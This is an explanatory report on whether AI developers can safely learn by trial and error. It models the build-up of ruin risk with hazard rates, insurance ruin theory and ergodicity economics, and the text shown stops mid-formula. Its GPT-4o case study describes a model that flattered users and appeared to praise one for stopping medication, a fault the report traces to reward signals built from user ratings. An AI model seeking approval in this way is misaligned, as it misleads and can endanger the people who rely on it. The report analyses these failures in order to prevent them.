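# When trial and error stops being a safe strategy for deploying AI

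## What is iterative deployment, and what does it need in order to work?

Iterative deployment means releasing an AI system in successive versions and using what happens after each release to correct the next version. The large AI developers release their chatbots and agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) this way, and some of them defend the practice as a way to make AI safer as well as to bring products to market. The approach is much older than AI. Engineers learned a good deal about bridges, boilers and aircraft from the ones that failed, and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error as a way to make whole societies safer.

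Trial and error works only as long as someone is able to learn from each error, and a bad enough error would leave no one to do that. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both written that advanced AI could fail catastrophically. So people dispute whether AI companies should release products and fix problems afterward, though hardly anyone questions this practice for a photo app.

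### The loop

In each cycle of iterative deployment, the developer releases a system, watches what it does in use, works out why something went wrong, patches the system and releases it again. A patch is any correction the developer makes after seeing a fault, such as retraining the model, adding a filter or a rule, or withdrawing the system.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Engineers take a model already trained on a large body of data and train it further on examples of good answers. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The scores reflect qualities the company wants, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Candidate versions go through automated tests, hands-on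 testing by experienced staff, safety checks and finally an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their responses with responses to the old one. If the results look good, OpenAI releases the new version to everyone. After that, the company learns from ratings, complaints and screenshots on social media, and uses some of this evidence in the tests for the next version. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024.

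Each cycle of the loop includes at least one trial, an exposure whose outcome could be good, bad or ruinous. A public release is the obvious example, but training runs and internal use by the company's staff also count because things can go wrong there too.

### Why developers release early

OpenAI gave its reasons for iterative deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), a few months after ChatGPT's release. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, was its term for systems generally smarter than humans.) The company expected to learn more from operating weaker systems than from planning alone, partly because most expert predictions in the field had so far been wrong. It wanted people and institutions to meet the technology gradually, with time to adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. It also hoped that deploying less powerful versions first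 would minimise what it called "one shot to get it right" scenarios. OpenAI was thus proposing iterative deployment as a remedy for the same danger that critics now see in it. It added that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted.

Anthropic gave similar reasons the same year, but they support something narrower. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it argued that researchers rarely make fast progress without close contact with what they study, and that nobody can plan methods for finding and fixing safety problems very far ahead. It mostly meant contact through training and evaluating models, which supports iteration, but the case for public release needs a further argument. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and put safety research ahead of offering it to the public. It also warned that learning from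 experience could mislead in the worst case, where nobody can control systems much more capable than people, because the evidence might look reassuring until such systems exist.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI based its case for iterative deployment on a claim about how AI progresses. If AGI arrives in one leap, people can only practise for that moment, and it makes sense to treat today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI explained its initial decision not to release GPT-2, an early language model, in this way. By 2025 it had come to see AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". That conclusion depends on how closely one system resembles the next, and OpenAI was more careful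 on this point, calling the lessons of earlier models useful but "not definitive" for later ones.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history. He worried that the new text tipped it towards releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This is a dispute about the burden of proof. Releasing by default is often reasonable when people can survive a mistake and fix it, but when an error could be ruinous, incontrovertible evidence may not arrive until the disaster happens.

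OpenAI's later statements put more weight on restraint. In July 2026, after a model built for very long tasks had misbehaved during internal use in ways that existing tests did not cover, OpenAI restated its case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. It argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers have to combine testing with limited access, close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. In this version of the argument, protection comes largely from limiting the release. That September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed an even earlier checkpoint. It wanted developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day.

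Anthropic and OpenAI both went a little further on 30 November 2026. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic was delaying training its next model by at least six weeks, and would from then on wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. In a commentary on that proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) thought it was a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

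### Ruin, and whose

Ruin is a loss that leaves whoever suffers it unable to make further trials. The definition has to include who suffers the loss, and leaving this out causes a good deal of confusion.

For a product, ruin means that its maker withdraws it for good. The company survives and usually learns a little from the failure. For a company, ruin means that lawsuits bankrupt it or a government shuts it down, and its competitors and regulators can then study what went wrong. Ruin is harder to picture for a society, but it would mean losing the institutions and infrastructure through which people there notice harm, argue about it and repair it. Other societies might still learn from what happened. For humanity, ruin means extinction or a permanent loss of the power to change course, with no one outside left to learn from it.

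Ruin at one level can be useful at the level above. Industries, for example, improve partly because bad products and careless firms disappear. But this is a poor reason for a company to feel confident about a trial, since the company can lose only what it has, while the harm to society may be greater. If it considers only its own ruin, it may accept a trial that society would refuse.

The size of a harm is separate from whether a society can recover from it. OpenAI described the possible harms of AI as ranging from those that affect one person, through "painful setbacks for humanity", to an irrecoverable loss of human thriving. A setback could be a catastrophe that kills a great many people without ruining a society, as long as that society can still learn. An event with no casualties could be ruinous if it permanently removed people's ability to correct what came after.

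### Five conditions

Iterative deployment corrects errors only if the errors meet several conditions. This report groups the conditions under five headings of its own. The developers mention most of them, but in different words and not as a list.

1. The error is survivable. Whoever has to learn from it is still there afterwards and still able to act.
2. Someone sees it. A fault that users enjoy, or that shows up only in private conversations, can last through many versions while the developer takes the silence for success.
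3. People understand it and repair it in time. The quantity to watch is the correction time, which runs from the start of a harm to a working repair and includes the time it takes to notice. It is short or long only by comparison with the speed at which the harm grows. Five days may do for a chatbot's manners and be hopeless for a cyberattack.
4. It does not strike everywhere at once. When a fault hits one group of users or one region, the others carry on and can help with the repair. Software makes this hard to arrange, because a single update can reach every user within a day or two.
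5. It tells people something about the next trial. A lesson carries over only as far as the next system resembles this one in the ways that matter.

Survivability is the only one of these conditions whose failure stops the loop outright. The others matter partly because they protect survivability. An error that nobody notices, or that people repair too slowly, can grow from a nuisance into something they cannot undo. The conditions can also partly make up for one another. For example, a fault that reaches everyone may do little damage if people repair it quickly.

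### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI went through the whole cycle of iterative deployment quickly and publicly in the spring of 2025. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and completed the rollout on Friday. The new version was sycophantic, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Users noticed within days and posted examples. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes a Reddit screenshot in which the chatbot appeared to tell someone it was proud of them for coming off their medication. It also reports that the chatbot reassured a user who claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster.

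By Sunday OpenAI could tell that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the unwanted behavior. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The correction time, from when the first users got the model to the end of the rollback, was roughly five days.

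None of the checks before launch measured sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but their approval was weak evidence because sycophancy can itself make a model more likeable. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because the user data was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

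Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The New York Times gave a harsher account, which Khaleej Times also ran as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. In it, four employees said that users preferred a candidate version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. According to The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In both accounts, people inside the company had noticed something wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics.

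OpenAI published its diagnosis on 2 May, after the rollback. Several changes that had each looked beneficial alone seemed to have combined badly. One was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together the changes had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI could remove the fault before understanding it because it had a working older version to return to. The software developer Simon Willison, who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared this one to a good outage postmortem on the day it came out (Willison, 2025).

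OpenAI used the lessons to revise its process for later launches. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an extra phase of testing with volunteers, and committed to blocking a launch over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when the metrics looked good. It also conceded that its tests would sometimes lag behind what it learned from real use.

So the loop largely worked, though less neatly than the five days suggest. The fault appeared nearly everywhere at once, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million. The damage stayed limited because the harm to most of them was slight and the rollback was easy, but a rollback could not undo the decision of anyone who really had stopped taking medication. OpenAI also saw only part of the problem. Absurd flattery is easy to show in a screenshot, but a long private conversation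 with someone who is losing touch with reality is not. The Times found that OpenAI "did not see the scale" of such conversations, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The March version that OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy too, according to The Decoder.

### Probability, independence and expected value

Nobody knows before a release how it will turn out, so any argument about whether to go ahead is about probabilities. A probability ranges from 0 for something impossible to 1 for something certain, so 0.01 means one chance in a hundred. People can estimate the probability for a coin toss or a common illness by counting past cases. There may be no past cases for a new kind of AI system, in which case the probability is a judgement about the evidence, and informed people can disagree widely about it.

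Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their probabilities. Suppose two safety checks each let through one fault in ten. If they are independent, one fault in a hundred gets past both. If they always miss the same faults, the second check adds nothing, and one fault in ten still gets past both.

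Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an update has a 99 per cent chance of making a company 10 million dollars and a 1 per cent chance of costing it 500 million. The expected value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9 million dollars, so the company would release the update if it went by expected value alone. But the result is the same whether or not the company could survive a loss of 500 million.

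## How does the chance of ruin build up over repeated trials?

A company that takes a 1 per cent risk of losing 500 million dollars will probably avoid the loss if it takes the risk only once. But if the loss would bankrupt it and it keeps releasing updates that each carry that risk, it is more likely than not to go bankrupt by the 69th update. The average result across many such companies could still look good, because it includes the gains of the lucky ones.

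How fast the risk builds up depends on the hazard, which is the probability of ruin in one trial given survival so far. The hazard may stay constant, fall as developers learn, or rise as systems become more capable. Ruin can also come from a series of losses that uses up a reserve, even when no single trial is likely to be ruinous.

### A constant hazard

If the hazard is p, the chance of surviving one trial is 1 − p. Surviving two trials means surviving the first and then the second, so the chance is (1 − p) × (1 − p). After n trials it is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that ruin has happened somewhere along the way is

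1 − (1 − p)^n

| Hazard per trial | 10 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

The chance of ruin is nearly equal to the hazard multiplied by the number of trials while that product is small. As the product grows, it overstates the risk, because ruin can happen only once. The formula requires the hazard to be the same on every trial, but the trials need not be independent, because the hazard is already conditional on surviving the earlier ones.

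This calculation matters for proposals to cap the risk that AI companies take. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave an example of such a rule in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026): "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". A company that stayed right at the limit would have about an 11 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year and about a 45 per cent chance within five. With three companies at the limit, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe within a year is about 30 per cent. So a cap like this is tolerable, if at all, only for a short and dangerous period.

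What counts as a trial also matters. A developer may count a release as one trial, but the released model may answer billions of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines aggregate risk as the probability that at least one of n queries produces a given behaviour, when the model answers each query once. If a model had a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a disastrous answer to any one query, the chance of at least one such answer over a billion queries would be about 63 per cent. Most rare behaviours are nowhere near ruinous, but a failure rate that sounds negligible for one answer may be far too high for a whole release.

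### When the hazard falls

If the hazard differs from trial to trial, the chance of surviving n trials is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ). *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) points out that with a constant hazard above zero, this product shrinks towards zero, so the probability of surviving forever is zero. Long-run survival is possible only if the hazards fall towards zero.

The hazards also have to fall fast enough. Suppose they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chances of surviving each trial are then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and when we multiply them together nearly everything cancels. The chance of surviving n trials is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero, so ruin is eventually certain. If we square each hazard, to get 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving n trials becomes (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which never drops below one half.

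The chance of surviving an unlimited number of trials is above zero only if the hazards add up to a finite number. For any hazard p, 1 − p is at most e^(−p), so the chance of survival is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, some chance of survival remains, provided that no single trial has a hazard of 1, because 1 − p is at least e^(−2p) when p is no more than one half. Statisticians who study lifetimes use the same condition. According to *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a finite total hazard over unlimited time leaves a "cure fraction" of long-term survivors. Economists' models of growth and existential risk also depend on this condition, including the one in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025).

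Even when ruin is eventually certain, it can be a very long way off. If the hazard is 1 per cent on the first trial and falls as 1/n, it is 0.5 per cent on the second trial and 0.33 per cent on the third. Ruin is then certain in the long run, but the chance of it is only about 5 per cent after 100 trials and 13 per cent after a million. It takes roughly 10^30 trials to reach 50 per cent. If the same first hazard falls as 1/n², the total chance of ruin is about 1.6 per cent however long the process goes on. A developer planning 20 or 100 releases should care about the total chance of ruin over those releases at least as much as the chance over an endless series.

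A decline like 1/n does happen in practice. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, by Brady, Anderson and Ball, examines what happens when engineers test a large program and fix each bug they find. Any one bug becomes exponentially less likely to survive as testing goes on. But the common bugs disappear first and leave behind many rare ones, so the chance that the next test fails falls only as k/t, where t is the number of tests so far and k is a constant. Making such a program ten times as reliable therefore takes about ten times as much testing. An earlier study of IBM mainframe operating systems had measured the same pattern.

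*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) derives a similar limit. A bug that causes a failure with probability λ per test has a chance of λ(1 − λ)^T of staying hidden for T tests and then causing a failure in the next one. This chance is greatest when λ = 1/(T + 1), because a more common bug would already have shown itself and a rarer one would probably stay hidden, but it is always below 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. For N bugs, the chance that the next test fails is below N/(eT). With 100 bugs and 10,000 tests, that is less than 0.4 per cent.

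If a fixed share of software failures were ruinous, the hazard of ruin would also fall at about a 1/n rate. It could not follow that rate forever in a program that nobody changed, because the program would run out of bugs. But AI developers keep changing their systems, and Bishop's limit does not hold right after a major change in how people use a program. The limit also depends on someone fixing each bug as soon as it causes a failure, which nobody could do after ruin.

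### Learning against growth

Developers learn from each release, and then they release something more capable. A simple model can include both effects. Suppose that each patch cycle multiplies the hazard by r and each gain in capability multiplies it by g. If r is 0.7, the patches remove 30 per cent of the hazard. If g is 1.5, the next system would be half as dangerous again without the patches. Starting from a first hazard of p₁, the hazard of the nth release is

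pₙ = p₁ × (rg)^(n − 1)

When rg is below 1, these hazards add up to p₁/(1 − rg), and long-run survival is possible. When rg is 1 or more, the sum is infinite and ruin is eventually certain. In the table, the first hazard is 1 per cent.

| r | g | rg | Ruin within 20 releases | Ruin ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.91 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| 0.66 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 17% | 63% |
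| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 28% | certain |

The figures are illustrative, with invented values of r and g. In the first row, capability does not grow and patching works well, so an endless series of releases is about as dangerous as 3.3 releases at the original hazard. The last row has the same patching, but capability grows faster than patching can offset. The hazard per release rises from 1 per cent to only about 2.5 per cent by the 20th release, yet the developer is more likely than not to be ruined by the 31st.

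Getting rg just below 1 does not make a developer safe. In the third row, long-run survival is possible but less likely than ruin. Ruin is eventually certain in the fourth row, but over 20 releases the two rows differ much less than they do in the long run.

OpenAI's argument for releasing weaker systems first makes some sense in this model. Suppose a developer splits each gain of 1.5 into two gains of about 1.22 and gets a full patch cycle after each, with r still at 0.7. Then rg falls to about 0.86, and the total chance of ruin is under 7 per cent instead of certain. But this works only if the developer learns as much from a small release as from a large one. If it learns only as much from two small releases together as from one large one, r rises to about 0.84 for each, and rg is above 1 again. The developer also needs twice as many trials to reach the same capability. If a small release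 is as hazardous as a large one, the chance of ruin is about 49 per cent over 40 small steps, compared with 28 per cent over 20 large ones.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a more detailed model of this kind, in which the hazard rises with the capability of a company's models and is scaled down by accumulated safety knowledge. Its main numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements about the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this scenario, a month of safety research at its usual share of computing power removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Capability grows so fast that the hazard still rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month over 18 months, or about 36 per cent a month on average. (A constant rate of 1.20 a month would mean about a 70 per cent chance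 of catastrophe within a month.) Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

The total chance of catastrophe in Gan's full-speed scenario is 75 per cent, but Gan took that figure from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to it. Other forecasts Gan mentions are much lower, including medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers. According to Gan, nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes. So people who agree on the mathematics can still disagree about whether rg is above or below 1, because they start from different numbers.

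One response is to reduce g. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argued for slowing gains in capability so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies making those gains. In the model, a slower pace helps if developers use the extra time to learn more between gains, but helps much less if they just wait.

The model also understates the risk by applying r to the whole hazard, because patches may reduce some dangers and leave others unchanged. Suppose the hazard has two parts, one that starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by 30 per cent with each release, and another that stays at 0.1 per cent. Over 100 releases the total chance of ruin is about 12.5 per cent, and most of that comes from the constant 0.1 per cent.

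Eubanks found the same problem with hard drives. If someone starts with one copy of a file, adds another every year and replaces any that fail, the chance of losing every copy in the same year falls very quickly. Even if each drive has a 50 per cent chance of failing in any year, the file has about a 29 per cent chance of lasting forever. But any constant yearly chance of losing all the copies at once, such as from a comet hitting the Earth, reduces that to zero. Humanity has no spare copies, so it has to survive by getting better at predicting what could kill it, which Eubanks thought was harder than adding copies.

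### Losses that drain a reserve

So far we have assumed that each trial either ruins someone or leaves them as they were. Many real losses instead use up some of their money, trust or spare capacity, and ruin comes when there is none left.

The oldest model of this is gambler's ruin. A gambler starts with i coins and bets one at a time against a casino with unlimited money, winning each bet with probability w and losing with probability q = 1 − w. Let x be the chance of ever being down by one coin. This happens if the gambler loses the first bet, with probability q, or wins it, with probability w, and later loses a net two coins, with probability x². So x = q + wx², which gives x = 1 or x = q/w. In a fair or unfavourable game, x is 1 and the gambler is certain to go broke. In a favourable game, x is q/w and the chance of losing all i coins is (q/w)^i.

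With a 51 per cent chance of winning each bet, a gambler with 10 coins has a 67 per cent chance of eventually going broke. With 100 coins, the chance is 1.8 per cent. The same favourable game can therefore be foolish for a player with few coins and quite safe for one with many. Unlike a constant hazard, the risk of ruin falls as the gambler's winnings grow.

Insurance companies face a similar problem, except that their losses vary in size. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced a model of this problem in 1903, and Harald Cramér later developed the model. An insurer starts with a reserve u and collects premiums at a steady rate c. Claims arrive at random, λ of them per year on average, with an average size of μ. Ruin happens if the reserve ever falls below zero, and ψ(u) is the probability of ruin.

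If claims cost more on average than premiums bring in, ruin is certain whatever the initial reserve, as *Computation of ruin probabilities for general discrete-time Markov models* (2013) notes. A larger reserve only delays it. If premiums exceed average claims, and very large claims are rare enough, then

ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru)

Here R is a positive number that depends on the premiums and the claims. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) gives its equation as λ(E[e^(RY)] − 1) = cR, where Y is the size of a claim and E is the expected value.

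To see why the bound holds, give the insurer a score of e^(−RU), where U is its current reserve. The score is close to zero when the reserve is large and above 1 when the reserve is negative. Premiums lower the score and claims raise it, and the equation for R makes these effects cancel on average. The expected score therefore stays at its starting value, e^(−Ru), where u is the starting reserve. An insurer's score is at least 1 at the moment of ruin, so if the probability of ruin were greater than e^(−Ru), the expected score would exceed its starting value, which is impossible.

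Doubling the reserve squares this bound, so a bound of 10 per cent becomes 1 per cent, and doubling the reserve again lowers it to 0.01 per cent. *On multivariate modifications of Cramer Lundberg risk model with constant intensities* (2018) describes how an insurer can also set its premiums to keep the chance of ruin below a chosen limit.

### When one loss can be enormous

All this depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If their sizes follow an exponential distribution, the chance of exceeding a given size falls by the same factor with each extra million dollars. For example, if the chance that a loss exceeds 10 million dollars is one in 100, the chance that it exceeds 20 million is one in 10,000, and for 40 million it is one in 100 million. Under a power law, the chance falls by the same factor each time the size doubles, so the corresponding chances might be one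 in 100, one in 400 and one in 1,600.

With a power law there is no R. The average of e^(RY) is infinite for every positive R, because e^(RY) grows faster than the chance of a huge claim shrinks. *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2026) notes that the classical theory no longer applies in this case. For large reserves, the chance of ruin is instead approximately

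ψ(u) ≈ λ/(c − λμ) × ∫ P(Y > z) dz, with the integral running from u to infinity

If the chance of a loss above z falls as z^(−α), with α greater than 1, this integral falls as u^(−(α − 1)), so doubling the reserve divides the chance of ruin by 2^(α − 1). The table starts from a 10 per cent chance of ruin in each case. It uses the bound for exponential losses and the approximation for power-law losses.

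| How the chance of a large loss falls | Original reserve | Doubled | Quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 10% | 7.1% | 5% |

The difference comes from how ruin happens. When large claims are exponentially rare, exhausting a big reserve usually takes a long run of bad luck, and exhausting one twice as big takes a run twice as long. When claim sizes follow a power law, a single huge claim usually exhausts the reserve. Exhausting a reserve twice as big takes a claim twice as large, which is only somewhat less likely.

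Small losses can have the same effect if they arrive together. In the 2026 paper on the subordinated model, claims arrive according to a random clock, which can jump ahead so that many arrive at once. If the sizes of these jumps are heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that very large jumps are far more common than under an exponential distribution, the combined losses are heavy-tailed too, even when no single claim is especially large.

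### A society's reserve

A society's capacity to absorb harm is also something like a reserve. It includes spare hospital beds, savings, backup systems, people who know how to repair things, and enough trust for everyone to cooperate in a crisis. Harms use up this capacity, and recovery rebuilds it. On this reading, a society can survive a long series of AI failures if it recovers faster than they drain its capacity and no single failure is too large. If it recovers more slowly, even great resilience only delays ruin.

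*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a similar path to catastrophe. It contrasts a single decisive event with smaller disruptions that accumulate and weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The trigger might be something society would have survived ten years earlier.

The comparison with an insurer is weakest in measurement. An insurer knows its balance and has years of claims to study, but no one has a single measure of how much more harm a society can absorb, and losses of trust and losses of hospital beds have no obvious common unit. People may also not notice the decline. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harm can build up through many uses and decisions without one recognisable event that reveals the overall process. There is also no long record of advanced AI systems causing very large harms, so it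 is hard to tell whether the worst losses would follow an exponential distribution, a power law or something else. Extra resilience helps enormously under an exponential distribution but rather little under a power law.

In the classical model, the size of the reserve also has no effect on the claims, but a society with depleted reserves probably suffers larger losses. A cyberattack, for example, does more damage when hospitals are already full and the engineers who could repair the systems are busy elsewhere. Each loss can then make the next one worse, so the standard formula would understate the risk.

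Finally, the things that absorb harm may themselves be exposed to AI. In one version of the insurance model, the insurer keeps its reserve in a risky investment with average return a and volatility σ. *A proof of a conjecture in the Cramér-Lundberg model with investments* (2010) shows that ruin is certain for any starting reserve if 2a/σ² is 1 or less, as it is with an average return of 2 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent. Although the formula does not carry over to a society, a similar concern applies. If hospitals, banks and repair crews all come to depend on the same AI systems, a failure of those systems could cause harm and, at the same time, leave society less able to absorb it.

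## Why can a gamble look good on average and still ruin almost everyone who repeats it?

The average wealth of a group of gamblers can rise every round while nearly all of them lose money, because a few enormous winners pull the average up. Someone who plays alone gets one individual result, not the average. The physicist Ole Peters and his colleagues have built a research programme called ergodicity economics on this difference, and their favourite example is a coin toss.

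### Peters's coin toss

A player bets everything on a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the game seems to pay 5 per cent a round.

Suppose the player starts with $100 and plays twice. The four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, which matches growth of 5 per cent a round, but three of the four leave the player worse off. A head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Heads and tails come up about equally often in a long game, so the player's wealth shrinks towards zero, as Wand, Kamps and Skjold (2024) explain in *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network*. It loses about 10 per cent every two rounds, or 5.1 per cent a round.

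After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about $13,150, but half of all players have 52 cents or less, and only about 14 per cent are ahead. More than half of the expected wealth comes from the roughly one player in 62,000 who throws at least 71 heads and ends up with more than $100 million. A group of 10,000 players would probably include no one that lucky, so the group's average would usually fall far short of $13,150. After 1,000 rounds about one player in 7,000 is ahead.

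The 5 per cent growth is an ensemble average, the mean outcome over many parallel copies of a process at one moment. The 5.1 per cent decline is a time average, which follows a single history for a long time. A quantity is ergodic if the two averages are equal. The idea comes from nineteenth-century physics. Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, describes how Ludwig Boltzmann and James Clerk Maxwell could not calculate the time average they wanted for molecules hitting the wall of a container, so they used an average over many imagined copies of the gas. That substitution works for a gas in equilibrium, but it can fail for a gambler's wealth, which usually grows or shrinks.

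Whether a quantity is ergodic depends on how the gamble repeats, as Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) argue in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*. Suppose the coin pays $50 for heads and costs $40 for tails, however rich the player is. The average gain is $5 a round, and a player who can keep going will gain about $5 a round over a long game too. The change in dollars is therefore ergodic in this version. When the coin multiplies wealth, the ergodic quantity is the change in the logarithm of wealth, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Its average is

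½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = ½ ln 0.9 ≈ −0.053

which is the 5.1 per cent decline. If we average the two multipliers first and then take the logarithm, we get ln 1.05, or about +0.049, which is the 5 per cent growth.

AI systems can also learn to take this gamble. In reinforcement learning, developers usually train a system to maximise its expected total reward, which is an ensemble average. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used proximal policy optimisation, a standard training method, to teach agents the coin game. The agents could choose how much of their wealth to bet. They did better than players who always bet everything, but still finished with less than they started with.

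### When the game can end

Peters's unlucky players keep getting poorer but never reach zero. Other gambles have an absorbing state, one that nobody leaves after entering, such as death.

Suppose that in each round a venture has a 95 per cent chance of growing by 20 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of losing everything. Its expected value grows by a factor of 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 a round, reaching about 700 times the starting value after 50 rounds. But by then about 92 per cent of such ventures will have lost everything. The other 8 per cent will have grown about 9,100-fold, and they account for the whole average. After 100 rounds the expected value is about 490,000 times the starting value, but fewer than one venture in 160 survives.

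Anyone who maximises expected wealth will want to play another round, however many they have already survived, because the next one always has an expected gain of 14 per cent. They never choose to stop, so they are certain to be ruined eventually.

An average can also mislead simply because it covers too short a time. Baumann and colleagues imagine a delivery robot that can earn 90 points per trip by going through a crowd, with a 1 per cent chance each time that someone destroys it on the way, or 80 points by taking a slower, perfectly safe route. For a single trip, the crowded route looks better because it earns about 89 points on average. But a robot that always goes through the crowd completes only 99 trips on average before someone destroys it, and by the 23rd trip the safe route has the higher expected total. Adding up the expected rewards over more trips is enough to correct this mistake.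 In the growing venture, looking further ahead only makes the expected value more attractive, because the survivors' wealth grows faster than their number shrinks.

### How much to stake

A player who can bet part of their money and keep the rest can turn Peters's game into a good one. Suppose they stake a share s of their wealth each round. Heads then multiplies their wealth by 1 + 0.5s, and tails multiplies it by 1 − 0.4s. The growth rate along a single history is

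g(s) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5s) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4s)

This is highest where its slope is zero, which means 0.5/(1 + 0.5s) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4s), so s = 0.25.

| Share staked | Growth of the ensemble average, per round | Growth of a single history, per round |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.62% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 75% | 3.75% | −1.9% |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% |

Betting as much as possible gives the highest average wealth across all players. Over time, though, a player does best by staking a quarter of their wealth each round, and anyone who stakes more than half loses money. After 100 rounds of staking a quarter, the median player has turned $100 into $186.

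This rule for sizing bets is the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who worked it out in 1956 for a gambler with private information about horse races. For the venture with a 5 per cent chance of total loss, the rule gives a best stake of 70 per cent of the player's wealth, provided they can lose only what they stake. Their wealth then grows by about 6.6 per cent a round. They will lose that 70 per cent about once every 20 rounds, but the 30 per cent they kept back lets them rebuild.

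The same odds can be attractive or ruinous, depending on whether the player can risk only part of what they have. A company can often do this with money, but a civilisation can't keep 30 per cent of itself out of reach of a danger that might destroy all of it.

### The St Petersburg paradox

The difference between the two averages also bears on one of the oldest puzzles about risk. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The payout is $1 if that takes one toss, and it doubles with each additional toss. Each possible outcome adds 50 cents to the expected payout (½ × $1, ¼ × $2, and so on), and since there is no limit to the number of tosses, the expected payout is infinite. By that measure, people should pay any price for a ticket, but Peters notes that they rarely offer more than $10.

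One answer is that no casino could pay the largest prizes. If it can pay at most about a billion dollars, the expected payout falls to about $15. Daniel Bernoulli gave a different answer in 1738. An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so he measured the value of money by its logarithm. Gabriel Cramer had suggested using the square root.

Peters gets the logarithm without asking how much anyone values money. He supposes that people keep meeting gambles like this one throughout their lives and asks how fast their wealth will grow if they accept. With wealth w and a ticket price of c, the growth rate is

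g = ½ ln((w − c + 1)/w) + ¼ ln((w − c + 2)/w) + ⅛ ln((w − c + 4)/w) + …

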